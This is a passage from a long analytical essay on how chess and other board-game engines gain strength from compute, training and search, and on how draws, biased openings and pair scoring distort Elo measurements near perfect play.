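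Hippke's ladder estimates how the new engine would have played on old hardware. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would have played at about Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1997, while PC engines on the hardware of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006. The estimate is rough because Hippke matched computers to years with an error of a factor of a few, and Stockfish had to be recompiled to run on the oldest processors.

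Running an old engine on new hardware proved harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke matched Rebel 6, from a family of engines that was among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. If Rebel had even a 0.3% chance of drawing each game, it would have had only a 5% chance of losing all 1,000. The result therefore implies a gap of at least about 1,130 Elo points but sets no upper limit on it. When one engine loses every game, testers can instead give it more time until the match is even and report the ratio of the two engines' times.

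Hippke estimated how much hardware and software each contributed to chess engines' progress by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Version 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match version 13. A good home computor became about 8 times faster between those years, which raised version 3's rating by about 189 Elo points. The two versions were 379 points apart on the CCRL rating list and 631 apart in Stockfish's own tests, so Hippke attributed 30–50% of the progress to hardware and 50–70% to software.

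The lower figure for hardware seems better, because the 189 points also came from matches between versions of Stockfish, so dividing them by the CCRL gap mixes two scales. We can avoid Elo altogether by counting doublings. Hardware provided three doublings and the software improvements were worth another five, so hardware's share is three eighths, or 38%.

Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke expected the split to hold at longer time controls. *Useful data* reports results that cast doubt on this. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time when version 17 had ten seconds, but about 16 times as much when version 17 had a minute. (The published matches stop at 8 times, with version 14 still behind, so the 16 appears to be an extrapolation.) This is a small version of Christiano's test, and it suggests that some of the improvement depends on having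 more compute. It also means that no single multiplier describes how much the software improved.

An old test in *Experiments* shows how far modern engines have moved away from shallow search. ProDeo, an old-fashioned engine, scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched four plies, but only 30% when both searched twelve. Searching to the same depth doesn't mean using the same amount of compute, but Stockfish's designers clearly gave up quality at shallow depths, where its users would never notice the loss.

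Calling the rest "software" is also complicated because, since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network that took compute to train. In a tournament between versions on identical hardware, the step from version 11 to version 12 added between 174 and 217 points depending on the openings, more than any other step from version 7 to version 15. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers could only have produced with large modern computers, or at least to measure its influence, but Hippke's comparison of versions 3 and 13 counts all such knowledge as software.

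### Sixty years of the best programs

Neil Thompson, an economist of computing at MIT (not the Thompson who built Belle), and his colleagues Ge and Manso took the historical approach in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They gathered ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, plotted rating against the logarithm of compute, and fitted a straight line.

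In chess, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling, and differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. In Go, the Elo gain was almost the same, 246 points per tenfold increase, but compute accounted for only 49% of the variation across 104 observations. Deep Blue's engineers had used a similar rule, 200 points per tenfold increase, when they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov.

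Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% in chess to factors such as algorithms that improved independently of compute. This understates the role of software. Programs improved in the same years that computers got faster, so the share attributed to compute includes any software progress that kept pace with it. If both had improved perfectly steadily, compute would have accounted for 100% of the variation, however much of the improvement came from software.

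The paper's own figures show that chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average while their compute grew 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, this growth in compute would produce 34 points a year, leaving less than 4 for everything else, including better software. Yet Stockfish gained between 555 and 661 points from version 7 to version 15 in the project's tournament on identical hardware. Matches between related versions exaggerate gains, but not by enough to make these gains small.

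Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by citing engineers' experiments. These experiments show that more compute makes programs stronger, but not that a doubling adds 73 points at every level. The fixed engines above gained far more than that at the bottom of their range and, in several tests, far less at the top.

The historical line is straight even though each engine's curve bends, because once a program has used up most of the gains from its search, a new one that plays better with the same compute replaces it. The line therefore measures the combined effect of faster computers and decades of programming work, and is a poor estimate of what doubling compute would do if the programming stopped.

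AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the year-end rating of the top chess program also rose almost linearly from 1984 to 2018. It used the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays engines against each other on standard hardware. The one notable exception was a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress. The association had introduced faster computers and a new version of the engine Rybka at the same time, but Rybka also produced a large jump on lists whose hardware had not changed.

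Chess programs took four to five decades to pass through the range of human players. Alex Bernstein's program of 1957, the first to play complete games, was at beginner level. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, counts about four decades from beginner level to passing Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* counts about 49 years, ending in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list and passed Kasparov's highest rating of 2851. The estimates differ mostly in how they define passing him. Winning a six-game match against the champion is weaker evidence of superiority than a higher rating, although the ratings come from separate pools. By July 2021, Stockfish 13 was rated 3547, 665 points above the human record. The best engines had gained about 645 points in the 15 years since Rybka, slightly more per year than the average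 since 1957.

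## Measuring what learned players gain from training and from search

In the matches between copies of one engine, only search compute varied, because the engine's chess knowledge was fixed. A program like AlphaZero gets its knowledge from practice games, so experimenters can also measure how much extra training compute adds and how much search that training can replace.

### How a program learns from its own games

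AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random. Before each move, the program runs several hundred simulations and counts how many started with each legal move. These counts are usually a better guide than the network's initial move probabilities. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that favours a move because it wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply and then directs more of the simulations to a safer move.

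After the game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the simulation counts and its value comes closer to the result. Let π be the share of simulations that a move received, p the network's probability for that move, v the network's value and z the result (1, 0 or −1). Training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over the legal moves. The improved network then guides the search in the next batch of games.

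Training stores the results of search in the network. A program with a better network needs fewer simulations to find the same move, so its developers can use compute for either training or search. Search improves a single move and must be run again after the opponent replies, whereas training happens once but has to improve the network for every position that might arise.

### Hex, from random play to perfect play

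Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* covers the whole range of ability at Hex. The two players take turns placing stones on a rhombic board, the first to connect their two sides wins, and draws are impossible. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and training time varied. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models and played them against each other, with each player searching 64 positions per move. Each pair played 1,024 games, for a total of about 700 million. The best players also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and scored about evenly against it. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero, so every other rating measures the distance from perfect play.

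For each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any model reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve starts flat, at the level of random play, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and flattens again at zero. On the climb, the fitted line is

Elo = 510 log10 C − 430n − 4400,

where C is training compute in arithmetic operations and n is the width of the board. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. Widening the board by one cell subtracts 430 points, and regaining them takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times the compute. Perfect play on the 9×9 board takes more than 100,000 times as much compute as on the 3×3 board, though even this was less than three hours' work for one graphics card.

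Two figures in the paper's text don't match its fitted curve. Jones writes that each increase in board size adds 500 points to the distance between random and perfect play and quadruples the compute needed to improve on random play at all. The fit implies 270 points and a factor of about two. The smaller figures are more plausible, because Jones puts the whole distance on the 9×9 board at 2,000 points, and four increases of 500 would already add up to that.

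Jones also checked whether cycles among the players had distorted the ratings. Rating every model only by its games against one top player gave noisier curves of the same shape, with a slope of 600 points per tenfold increase instead of 510.

### A toy model of the slope

Jones noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two thirds of the games, and credited Paul Christiano with pointing out a much simpler game that behaves the same way. In that game, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins.

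Suppose A draws a numbers and B draws b from the same distribution. Each of the a + b numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so

A's chance of winning = a / (a + b).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength equal to compute. Ten times the compute gives ten times the strength, which is 400 Elo points.

| | Toy model | Hex, all players against each other | Hex, against one top player |
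|---|---|---|---|
| Elo per tenfold increase in compute | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Elo per doubling | 120 | 150 | 181 |
| Score with twice the compute | 67% | 70% | 74% |
| Score with ten times the compute | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| Exponent α (strength ∝ compute^α) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The toy model's error is small for one doubling of compute but accumulates over many. For a thousandfold increase, the model predicts a gain of 1,200 points, while the Hex slope gives 1,500. An exponent above 1 also means strength grew faster than compute, so returns that look logarithmic in Elo were increasing on the strength scale.

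Jones suggests that a Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the player with the better strategy wins. He treats the toy model's resemblance to Hex as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. The toy model has no ceiling, since one more draw always has some chance of beating the best number so far, so it can describe only the rising part of the curve.

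### Exchanging training for search

On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move and compared combinations of training and search that gave the same rating. With ten times more training, a player needed about 15 times less search to reach the same rating, down to the minimum of one position. If ten times more training adds 500 points, this ratio implies that ten times more search adds about 425. For any one network, however, the gains from search eventually levelled off.

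Whether extra training or extra search is the better use of compute depends on how much the program will play. Suppose a program has been trained with T units of compute and is expected to use S units on search over its lifetime. Training ten times as much and searching a fifteenth as much would use 10T + S/15 units, which is less than T + S only if S is more than about 9.6 times T. Extra search therefore takes less compute for a program that will play a single match, while a program with millions of users may justify the extra training.

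### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros made similar measurements in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five marbles and must rotate a quarter of the board after placing each one. They trained each configuration six times, starting from different random weights, and rated 1,326 players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

Strength rose as training compute to the power 0.55 in both games. That is 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the slope in Hex. A player trained with twice its opponent's compute should therefore score 59%, compared with 70% in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why the slopes differ, but they suggest that the cause may be the games or the design of the networks. They varied only the width of their networks, while Jones also varied depth. They also warn that better training settings could change their exponents.

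With ample training, strength rose in proportion to the number of network weights raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, or about 350 Elo points per tenfold increase in size. The best network size should grow as compute raised to the power 0.55 / 0.88, the compute exponent divided by the size exponent, so ten times the compute should go with a network about four times larger.

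A flat tail in a training curve is weak evidence that returns to training are running out, because a single network's rating flattens as it approaches its own limit, while a larger network given the same compute might still be improving. Neumann and Gros found that the best use of a fixed training budget was to stop long before a network had finished improving. AlphaZero's published curves have long, nearly flat tails. If the same law held in chess and Go, its networks were up to 100 times too small for their training compute.

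Larger networks take longer for each evaluation. When Neumann and Gros gave all Connect Four players the same compute per move, those with larger networks had to run fewer simulations, and beyond a certain size, enlarging the network no longer made the player stronger.

Connect Four has a perfect solver, so Neumann and Gros could check where the line ended. Ratings followed the straight line until the players were within about 10 points of perfect play. Testing related players against each other could have skewed the results, so they also rated the players against versions of the solver modified to make errors, and got almost the same slope. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best player ten times as many simulations and a database of perfect opening moves.

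### When larger networks got worse

In Oware and Checkers, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Perfect play can't explain the fall, since it would only make ratings level off, and Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) traced the decline to the positions that the programs saw most often.

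In all four games, the frequency of positions roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the nth most common position appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. The networks made smaller errors on positions they saw more often. This works well in Connect Four because the common positions are the openings and games diverge from there. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. Beyond about the 160 most common Oware positions, over 80% come from late in the game.

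Larger Oware networks evaluated these endings better but the openings worse. The gain was worth less than the loss, since even a short search can handle a nearly empty board. The largest network's error on opening positions fell early in training and later rose again. Neumann and Gros suspect that opening positions are easier to forget because their values change as the players improve, whereas a decided ending keeps the same value. This explanation is incomplete, because leaving the late positions out of training did not fix the problem.

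### Go with and without search

Better training methods let KataGo, an open-source Go program, surpass ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about one-fiftieth of the training compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared the two programs at 1,600 simulations per move. KataGo overtook ELF after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, while ELF had needed about 74.

Wu also removed KataGo's improvements one at a time. After about two days of training, the reduced versions were 53 to 190 Elo points behind the full version, which Wu equates to training 1.25 to 1.65 times more slowly. These figures imply a slope of roughly 550 to 870 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The slope is steep partly because it comes from an early stage of training, and games between related networks may exaggerate it.

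In Go, search raises a trained network from professional to superhuman play. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search, while the full program was rated about 5,000. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates how much search adds to the rating of a later KataGo network, on a scale where the best human had 3,845 points.

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
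| No search | 2,738 |
| 8 | 3,063 |
| 512 | 4,500 |

The first rating is that of a weak professional. It rests on a chain of comparisons between programs, starting from the assumption that ELF with 80,000 simulations would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. If that assumption is wrong, all three ratings would shift, but the gaps between them would stay the same.

The same paper plots rating against the logarithm of the number of simulations for several KataGo networks. The lines are roughly straight and parallel, so search added about as much to a strong network as to a weak one. Extending one of these lines from 1,600 to 80,000 simulations adds 834 points, or about 490 per tenfold increase. The ratings in the table rise by about 800 points per tenfold increase between 8 and 512 simulations. The two slopes come from different networks, and one is an extrapolation, so they are only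 weak evidence that gains from search in Go shrink as simulations increase.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to reproduce the results of a chess engine's search. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate the moves in positions from 10 million human games and trained the networks to predict its evaluations. To play, a network scores every legal move and picks the highest-scoring one, without looking at any replies.

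The networks of 9, 136 and 270 million weights reached 2025, 2259 and 2299 Elo points in a tournament among programs. The gain per doubling of size was 60 points between the first two networks and 40 between the last two, but the second figure has a margin of error of about 22 points, so this is not good evidence of diminishing returns. The largest network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. Its Lichess rating was 2895 against humans but 2299 against other programs, another example of how much a rating depends on the pool of opponents.

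The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero at three levels of search.

| Method | AlphaZero | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Play the most probable move | 1777 | 2292 |
| Evaluate the position after each legal move | 1992 | 2418 |
| Run 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

"Without search" can mean either of the first two rows, and the method in the second row evaluates each legal move separately. Comparisons should therefore count operations as well as rating points. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a Leela network designed around the geometry of the chessboard. The network reached 2374 points with 7.6 billion operations by playing its most probable move, while the 270-million-weight network used 427 billion operations to reach 2299 points. The new design thus played at least as well with about a fiftieth of the compute.

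The better network also helped once search was added. In 2,000-game matches, the full Leela engine was over 100 points stronger with it than with an earlier network of similar size, and Leela later won several online tournaments ahead of Stockfish. But *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was still rated higher on the CCRL list in April 2026, at 3652 to Leela's 3444.

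Braun gives the most detailed recent curve for search in a learned chess program. Training took two and a half days on eight graphics cards, which cost $43 to rent. The program then played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 at several fixed levels.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
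| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the drop after 1,000 simulations is clear but the difference between the last two gains is not. The deeper searches also ran several simulations at once, which can make each one less useful. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a similar gain for another chess network, ChessLFM. The network's own search adds about 310 points and takes 30 times as long per move, a gain of about 63 points per doubling of time.

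Braun also trained a network with one-thirteenth as many weights to imitate the full one. With 100,000 simulations it reached 2,873 points, about level with the full network at 1,000 simulations, so it needed a hundred times as many simulations and roughly seven times as much arithmetic. In an earlier test at shallow depths, a similar small network needed 850 simulations to match its teacher at 64, which is about equal arithmetic. Extra search therefore substituted fairly well for a better network at shallow depths but poorly at greater depths, and a single exchange rate like the one from Hex would not fit both cases.

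### From small games to large ones

When a player stops improving with training, the reason is easier to find in a small game. Connect Four players stopped improving within 10 points of a perfect solver, so they had reached the game's ceiling. Other training settings produced stronger Oware players, so the ones that stopped improving had not reached theirs. Chess has no perfect solver, but a stronger program can still show that a player is below the ceiling. Braun's program stopped gaining much from further training while still about 400 points below the strongest settings of Stockfish 13, so its training method or its network must have been the limit.

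*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also found that the benefit of a larger chess network depended on how it was trained. With 100,000 games to learn from, an ordinary network chose the right move 37% of the time with four layers and did no better with eight. A network that also learned to predict future moves improved from 43% to 49% with the same increase in layers.

The measured slopes are less likely to carry over. In three small games with nearly the same learning algorithm, a tenfold increase in training compute added either 220 or 500 Elo points, so there is no standard figure for chess or Go. The compute needed for perfect play is no safer to extrapolate. If it grows by a factor of 7 with each added row and column, a 19×19 Hex board would need about 280 million times the compute of a 9×9 board, and MoHex could not confirm that the resulting play was perfect.

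The games also differ in how easily they end in draws. Hex has no draws, and the first player wins both Connect Four and Pentago with perfect play, so strong players can keep exploiting each other's mistakes until play is almost perfect. In Braun's closest chess matches, the share of draws rose from 24% without search to 56% at 100,000 simulations. Some of the shrinking gain from search may therefore come from games that the stronger player had no way to win.

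## Correcting for draws as play nears perfection

Chess programs that play very well draw most of their games, and the Elo formula counts a draw as evidence that two players are equal. If two programs both improve, the rating gap between them can therefore shrink even though one still makes half as many mistakes as the other. Anyone measuring returns at the top of the scale needs to separate this effect from a real fall in how much extra compute improves play.

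### How draws shrink a rating gap

Suppose that the game value of chess is a draw. Then a player can win only if the opponent makes a losing mistake, meaning a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one. Let A make such a mistake in a share a of games and B in a share b. Assume for simplicity that the mistakes are independent, that a mistake by one player loses the game, and that mistakes by both cancel out. Then

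A's share of wins = b(1 − a)

A's share of losses = a(1 − b)

A's expected score = ½ + (b − a)/2.

The score depends on the difference between the two error rates, and this difference shrinks as both players improve. In the table below, A always makes half as many losing mistakes as B.

| B errs in | A errs in | A wins | Draws | A loses | A's Elo lead | A's wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
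| 40% of games | 20% | 32% | 56% | 12% | 70 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 74% | 8% | 35 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 86% | 4.5% | 17 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 1% | 2.0% | 97% | 1.0% | 3 | 2.0 |

A's lead falls from 70 points to 3, although A is twice as reliable as B throughout. A's ratio of wins to losses changes much less and settles at 2, the ratio of B's error rate to A's. The win-loss ratio is a better guide to relative reliability near perfect play, so experimenters should publish wins, draws and losses separately instead of only a score.

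This correction doesn't reduce the number of games needed to show that A is ahead. By the standard-error formula for chess matches, A's lead exceeds its 95% margin of error after about 40 games in the first row and about 1,100 in the last. In real games, unlike in the model, an opponent may also overlook a losing mistake, and the game can then still end in a draw.

### World championships by correspondence

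The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players consult engines, and its standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves. Its recent world championship finals therefore combine strong engines with far more thinking time than any engine match provides. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the first 32 finals, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the result of the 33rd.

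| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 14th | 1994–99 | 105 | 46 | 43.8% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

(CCLA prints 90.9% for the 31st final, but 121 draws in 136 games is 89.0%.)

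Draws were already becoming more common before engines could help much, but most of the rise came afterwards. The draw rate then seems to dip after the 30th final, partly because of two players. In the 32nd final, the last-placed player lost 13 of 16 games. A contributor to the US chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of the lost games through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even. Those losses therefore probably had little to do with the quality of play. If that player's other three games were draws, the remaining 16 players drew 116 of their 120 games against each other, or 97%.

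Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died in December 2023 with ten of his games in the 33rd final unfinished. His opponents in those games received wins. The other 126 games were all played to a finish and drawn, so those ten opponents shared the title.

The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organisers could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. By 23 August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, all in draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). One of the unfinished games may still produce a win, since players have more reason to continue when one side has winning chances. The federation has scheduled the 35th final for 2027.

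With no wins in 126 games, the true share of decisive games could still be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. Even a player who won every decisive game would score only 51.2%, a lead of 8 Elo points. Ratings from such a tournament could hardly distinguish the best player from the others.

These draws don't prove that the players play perfectly. A perfect opponent might punish mistakes that all the finalists overlook, and finalists who rely on the same engine probably overlook many of the same ones. Uski (2023), who began the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, attributed the draws to 17 versions of Stockfish playing each other. Some players also settle for a draw early. The thread includes a 15-move game between two of the eventual joint champions that ended with White's bishop and Black's queen moving back and forth.

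### What a human can still add

Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd final, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that Hans Berliner won the 5th final in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. In 1996, when commercial engines were still too weak to matter much, Edwards won a North American tournament with nine more wins than losses. He won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Modern engines found serious mistakes in almost all of his old games.

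For a time, Edwards could still win by doing more research than the opponent. In one game the players followed a published opening line to a position where the book recommended castling. Engines rated castling highly because White would be a pawn ahead, but it led to an endgame in which Black could block the pawn and draw. Edwards had prepared a rook move instead, which led to an endgame that White could win. Engines of the time could not search far enough ahead to find the win.

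Edwards thinks the main remaining hope for a human is slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked, because such a plan can extend beyond an engine's search. In the world final, Edwards tried to make Sergey Osipov push a pawn step by step to a square where it would weaken Black's defence. The first step took dozens of moves. Edwards believed the next step was also possible but would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and either player can claim a draw after 50 such moves. Edwards tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

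Players still need good hardware, however. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards reports that Russian players finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad and attributes this mainly to sanctions, which kept them from getting high-performance computers. If so, extra compute was still preventing losses in that event. But three of the ten joint winners of the 33rd final were Russian, so any hardware shortage did not hold back every Russian player.

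### Ranking draws or imposing openings

The ICCF has to choose champions and qualifiers for the next stage, which is difficult when everyone has the same score. It has tried several remedies, and each changes what the tournament measures.

An optional tie-break in the ICCF (2025) rules rewards players for predicting their opponents' moves. Between two preset move numbers, a player must send each move with at least one conditional move, which is a reply to a move the opponent might make. If the opponent plays the predicted move, the player earns a point. According to the German federation's news page, BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025), the Janko Bohak Memorial uses this system. It would separate players with equal scores, but if everyone consults Stockfish, it may mostly reward guessing what Stockfish recommends.

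Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, proposed grading the draws. A win counts 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material at the end counts 3–1, and an even draw counts 2–2. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws. Nickel organised a tournament of 13 strong players, starting in November 2025, to test Rutar's scale as a tie-break. One reader objected that extra material does not always mean better winning chances, and that players would stop making sacrifices. In reply to earlier comments, Rutar had argued that the scale makes moving first more valuable, so White would have a reason to avoid lifeless openings.

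I think the reader's objection is right about measurement. A draw with an extra bishop is still a draw, and a player who aims for 3–1 results is playing a slightly different game from chess. A stronger player may have more room to score in that game, but its results would not measure how far anyone is from perfect play in ordinary chess.

The ICCF has also tried making players start from unequal positions. *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025) announced an unrated trial with openings supplied by the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition between programs. Gareth Yeo and Tansel Turgut, who later became one of the ten joint world champions, had proposed the idea. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* began in September 2025 with seven players rated at least 2500, who play each other twice. One of them, Harvey Williamson, wrote in Uski's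 (2025) forum thread, *ICCF tries to value draws*, that it was nice to play in a tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws. But if White wins nearly all of those games, the players will still finish level, as engine matches with the same kind of opening illustrate.

### Biased openings in engine matches

TCEC ends each season with a superfinal, usually 100 games between the two best engines. The news site Chessdom lists the superfinals that Stockfish won.

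| Season | Dates | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2018–19 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 31 |
| 20 | 2020–21 | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 | 21 |
| 24 | 2023 | Leela | 20 | 64 | 16 | 14 |
| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 14 |
| 26 | 2024 | Leela | 31 | 52 | 17 | 49 |
| 27 | 2024–25 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 60 |
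| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 |

Draws in TCEC fell from 81 to 36 as the engines got stronger, whereas draws in correspondence chess rose. This is because TCEC chooses the first moves for both engines and picks openings that favour one side.

Season 20 comes close to a controlled experiment on this. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Jeroen Noomen, who selected the openings, arranged them from least to most biased. In the first 70 games, Stockfish and Leela won five each and drew 60. In the last 30, Stockfish won nine, Leela won three, and 18 were draws. The share of decisive games rose from 14% to 40% in one match between the same two engines.

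The contrast was even sharper in Season 26. The superfinal between Stockfish and Leela had 52 draws in 100 games, but a separate set of 100 fast bonus games between them from the normal opening position were all draws, according to a post in the forum thread *Chess is a Draw*. This result shows only that neither engine won by exploiting a mistake by the other, and the true share of decisive games could still have been about 3%. It does not establish the post's conclusion that both engines play perfectly from that position.

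### Scoring game pairs

As in other engine matches, the engines play each opening twice with the colours swapped. An engine wins the pair if it scores more than one point from the two games, typically by winning with the favourable side and drawing with the other. If both engines win with the favourable side, the pair is a tie.

The last ten games of Season 28, recounted in the blog post *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), include every common outcome.

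| Games | First game | Second game | Result of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91–92 | Draw | Stockfish wins | Stockfish wins 1½–½ |
| 93–94 | Leela wins | Draw | Leela wins 1½–½ |
| 95–96 | Draw | Draw | 1–1 |
| 97–98 | Leela wins with White | Stockfish wins with White | 1–1 |
| 99–100 | Draw | Stockfish wins | Stockfish wins 1½–½ |

The blog post also mentions five pairs won by Leela and one pair in which Stockfish won both games, after Leela ran out of time in a drawn position. Combined with the final score of 36 wins to 21, these figures imply that Stockfish won 19 pairs, Leela won 5 and 26 were tied. In 10 of the tied pairs both games were drawn, and in the other 16 each engine won once, so 32 of the 57 decisive games cancelled out.

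Counting pairs also changes the apparent size of the lead. Stockfish scored 57.5% of the points from individual games, a lead of 53 Elo points. If each pair counts as one contest, it scored 64%, a lead of 100 Elo points. Both figures come from the same 100 games, so a pair rating from one match is not comparable with a game rating from another.

Pairs are more useful for calculating the margin of error. The usual formula assumes that games are independent, but when an opening favours White, a win for one engine makes a win for the other more likely in the return game. Treating the games as independent gives a lead of 53 ± 52 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Using the spread of results across the 50 pairs gives 53 ± 33. The organisers' choice of openings therefore gives a more precise result from the same number of games, provided that the analyst calculates the margin from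 pairs.

More bias helps only up to a point. If an opening is a certain draw, both games are draws, and if White is certain to win, each engine wins once, so neither kind of opening shows which engine is stronger. The informative openings are near the border between a win and a draw, where a better engine may convert an advantage that its opponent can't, or hold a position that its opponent would lose. These openings are hard to identify in advance. In Season 20, games 5 and 6 were supposed to be among the most balanced, yet White won both. Noomen had taken the line from published analysis, and Sadler recalls that Stockfish needed to search deeply before it found a clear advantage for White.

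Matches from biased openings therefore measure how well an engine converts advantages and defends bad positions. Engines still differ in this skill, but it doesn't necessarily affect results from the starting position, where an engine can avoid bad positions altogether. The organisers also partly control the size of the measured lead, since biased openings enlarge measured gains, as they did in the Stockfish project's tests. So the rise in Stockfish's TCEC lead from 3 points to 63 could come from better play, different opponents or more revealing openings, and the scores alone can't separate these causes.

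To tell whether an engine is still improving, an analyst should use biased openings, keep the same set throughout and report results by pair. To find out whether the improvement still helps win ordinary games, the analyst also needs to test from the starting position or balanced openings.

### Estimating the rating of perfect play

Draws make small differences in skill hard to see, but they also suggest a way to estimate how much room for improvement remains. In a 2018 post published by Princeton CITP, Felten imagined a player, Alice, who chooses a wrong move 1% of the time and makes 50 moves per game. Felten reasoned that Alice errs once every two games and plays half of her games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, she would draw that half and at worst lose the rest, scoring at least 25%. Perfect play is therefore at most about 200 Elo points above Alice.

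The sum needs a small correction. Alice makes an average of half a mistake per game, but some games contain two or more, so more than half contain none. The chance of 50 correct moves in a row is

0.99^50 = 0.605.

Alice therefore plays about 61% of games without error and scores at least 30% against perfect play. The gap is then at most

400 log10(0.6975 / 0.3025) ≈ 145 Elo points.

The same calculation for other error rates shows how little rating is left once errors become rare.

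| Chance of an error per move | Games without error | Lowest score against perfect play | Largest gap to perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 18% | 261 |
| 1% | 61% | 30% | 145 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 39% | 78 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 48% | 17 |

Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% can gain up to 116 points, while cutting it from 0.5% to 0.1% removes four fifths of the errors but can gain only about 61 points.

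The calculation gives an upper limit on the gap because it treats every wrong move as fatal. If many of the errors only delayed a win or made a draw harder, the true gap would be smaller. The calculation does not depend much on perfect play leading to a draw. If White could always win, Alice would still take half the points from error-free games, as long as the players took turns playing White.

The assumption of a constant error rate matters more. Alice might err in 1% of the positions that arise against ordinary opponents, but a perfect opponent could choose moves that keep the game value and lead to the positions she plays worst, so the limit of 145 points would no longer hold. Longer games also raise the limit, since at 100 moves per game a 1% error rate allows a gap of about 260 points. In arguing for a ceiling, Regan avoids this problem by assuming a fixed share of draws against any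 strategy, but that share is unknown.

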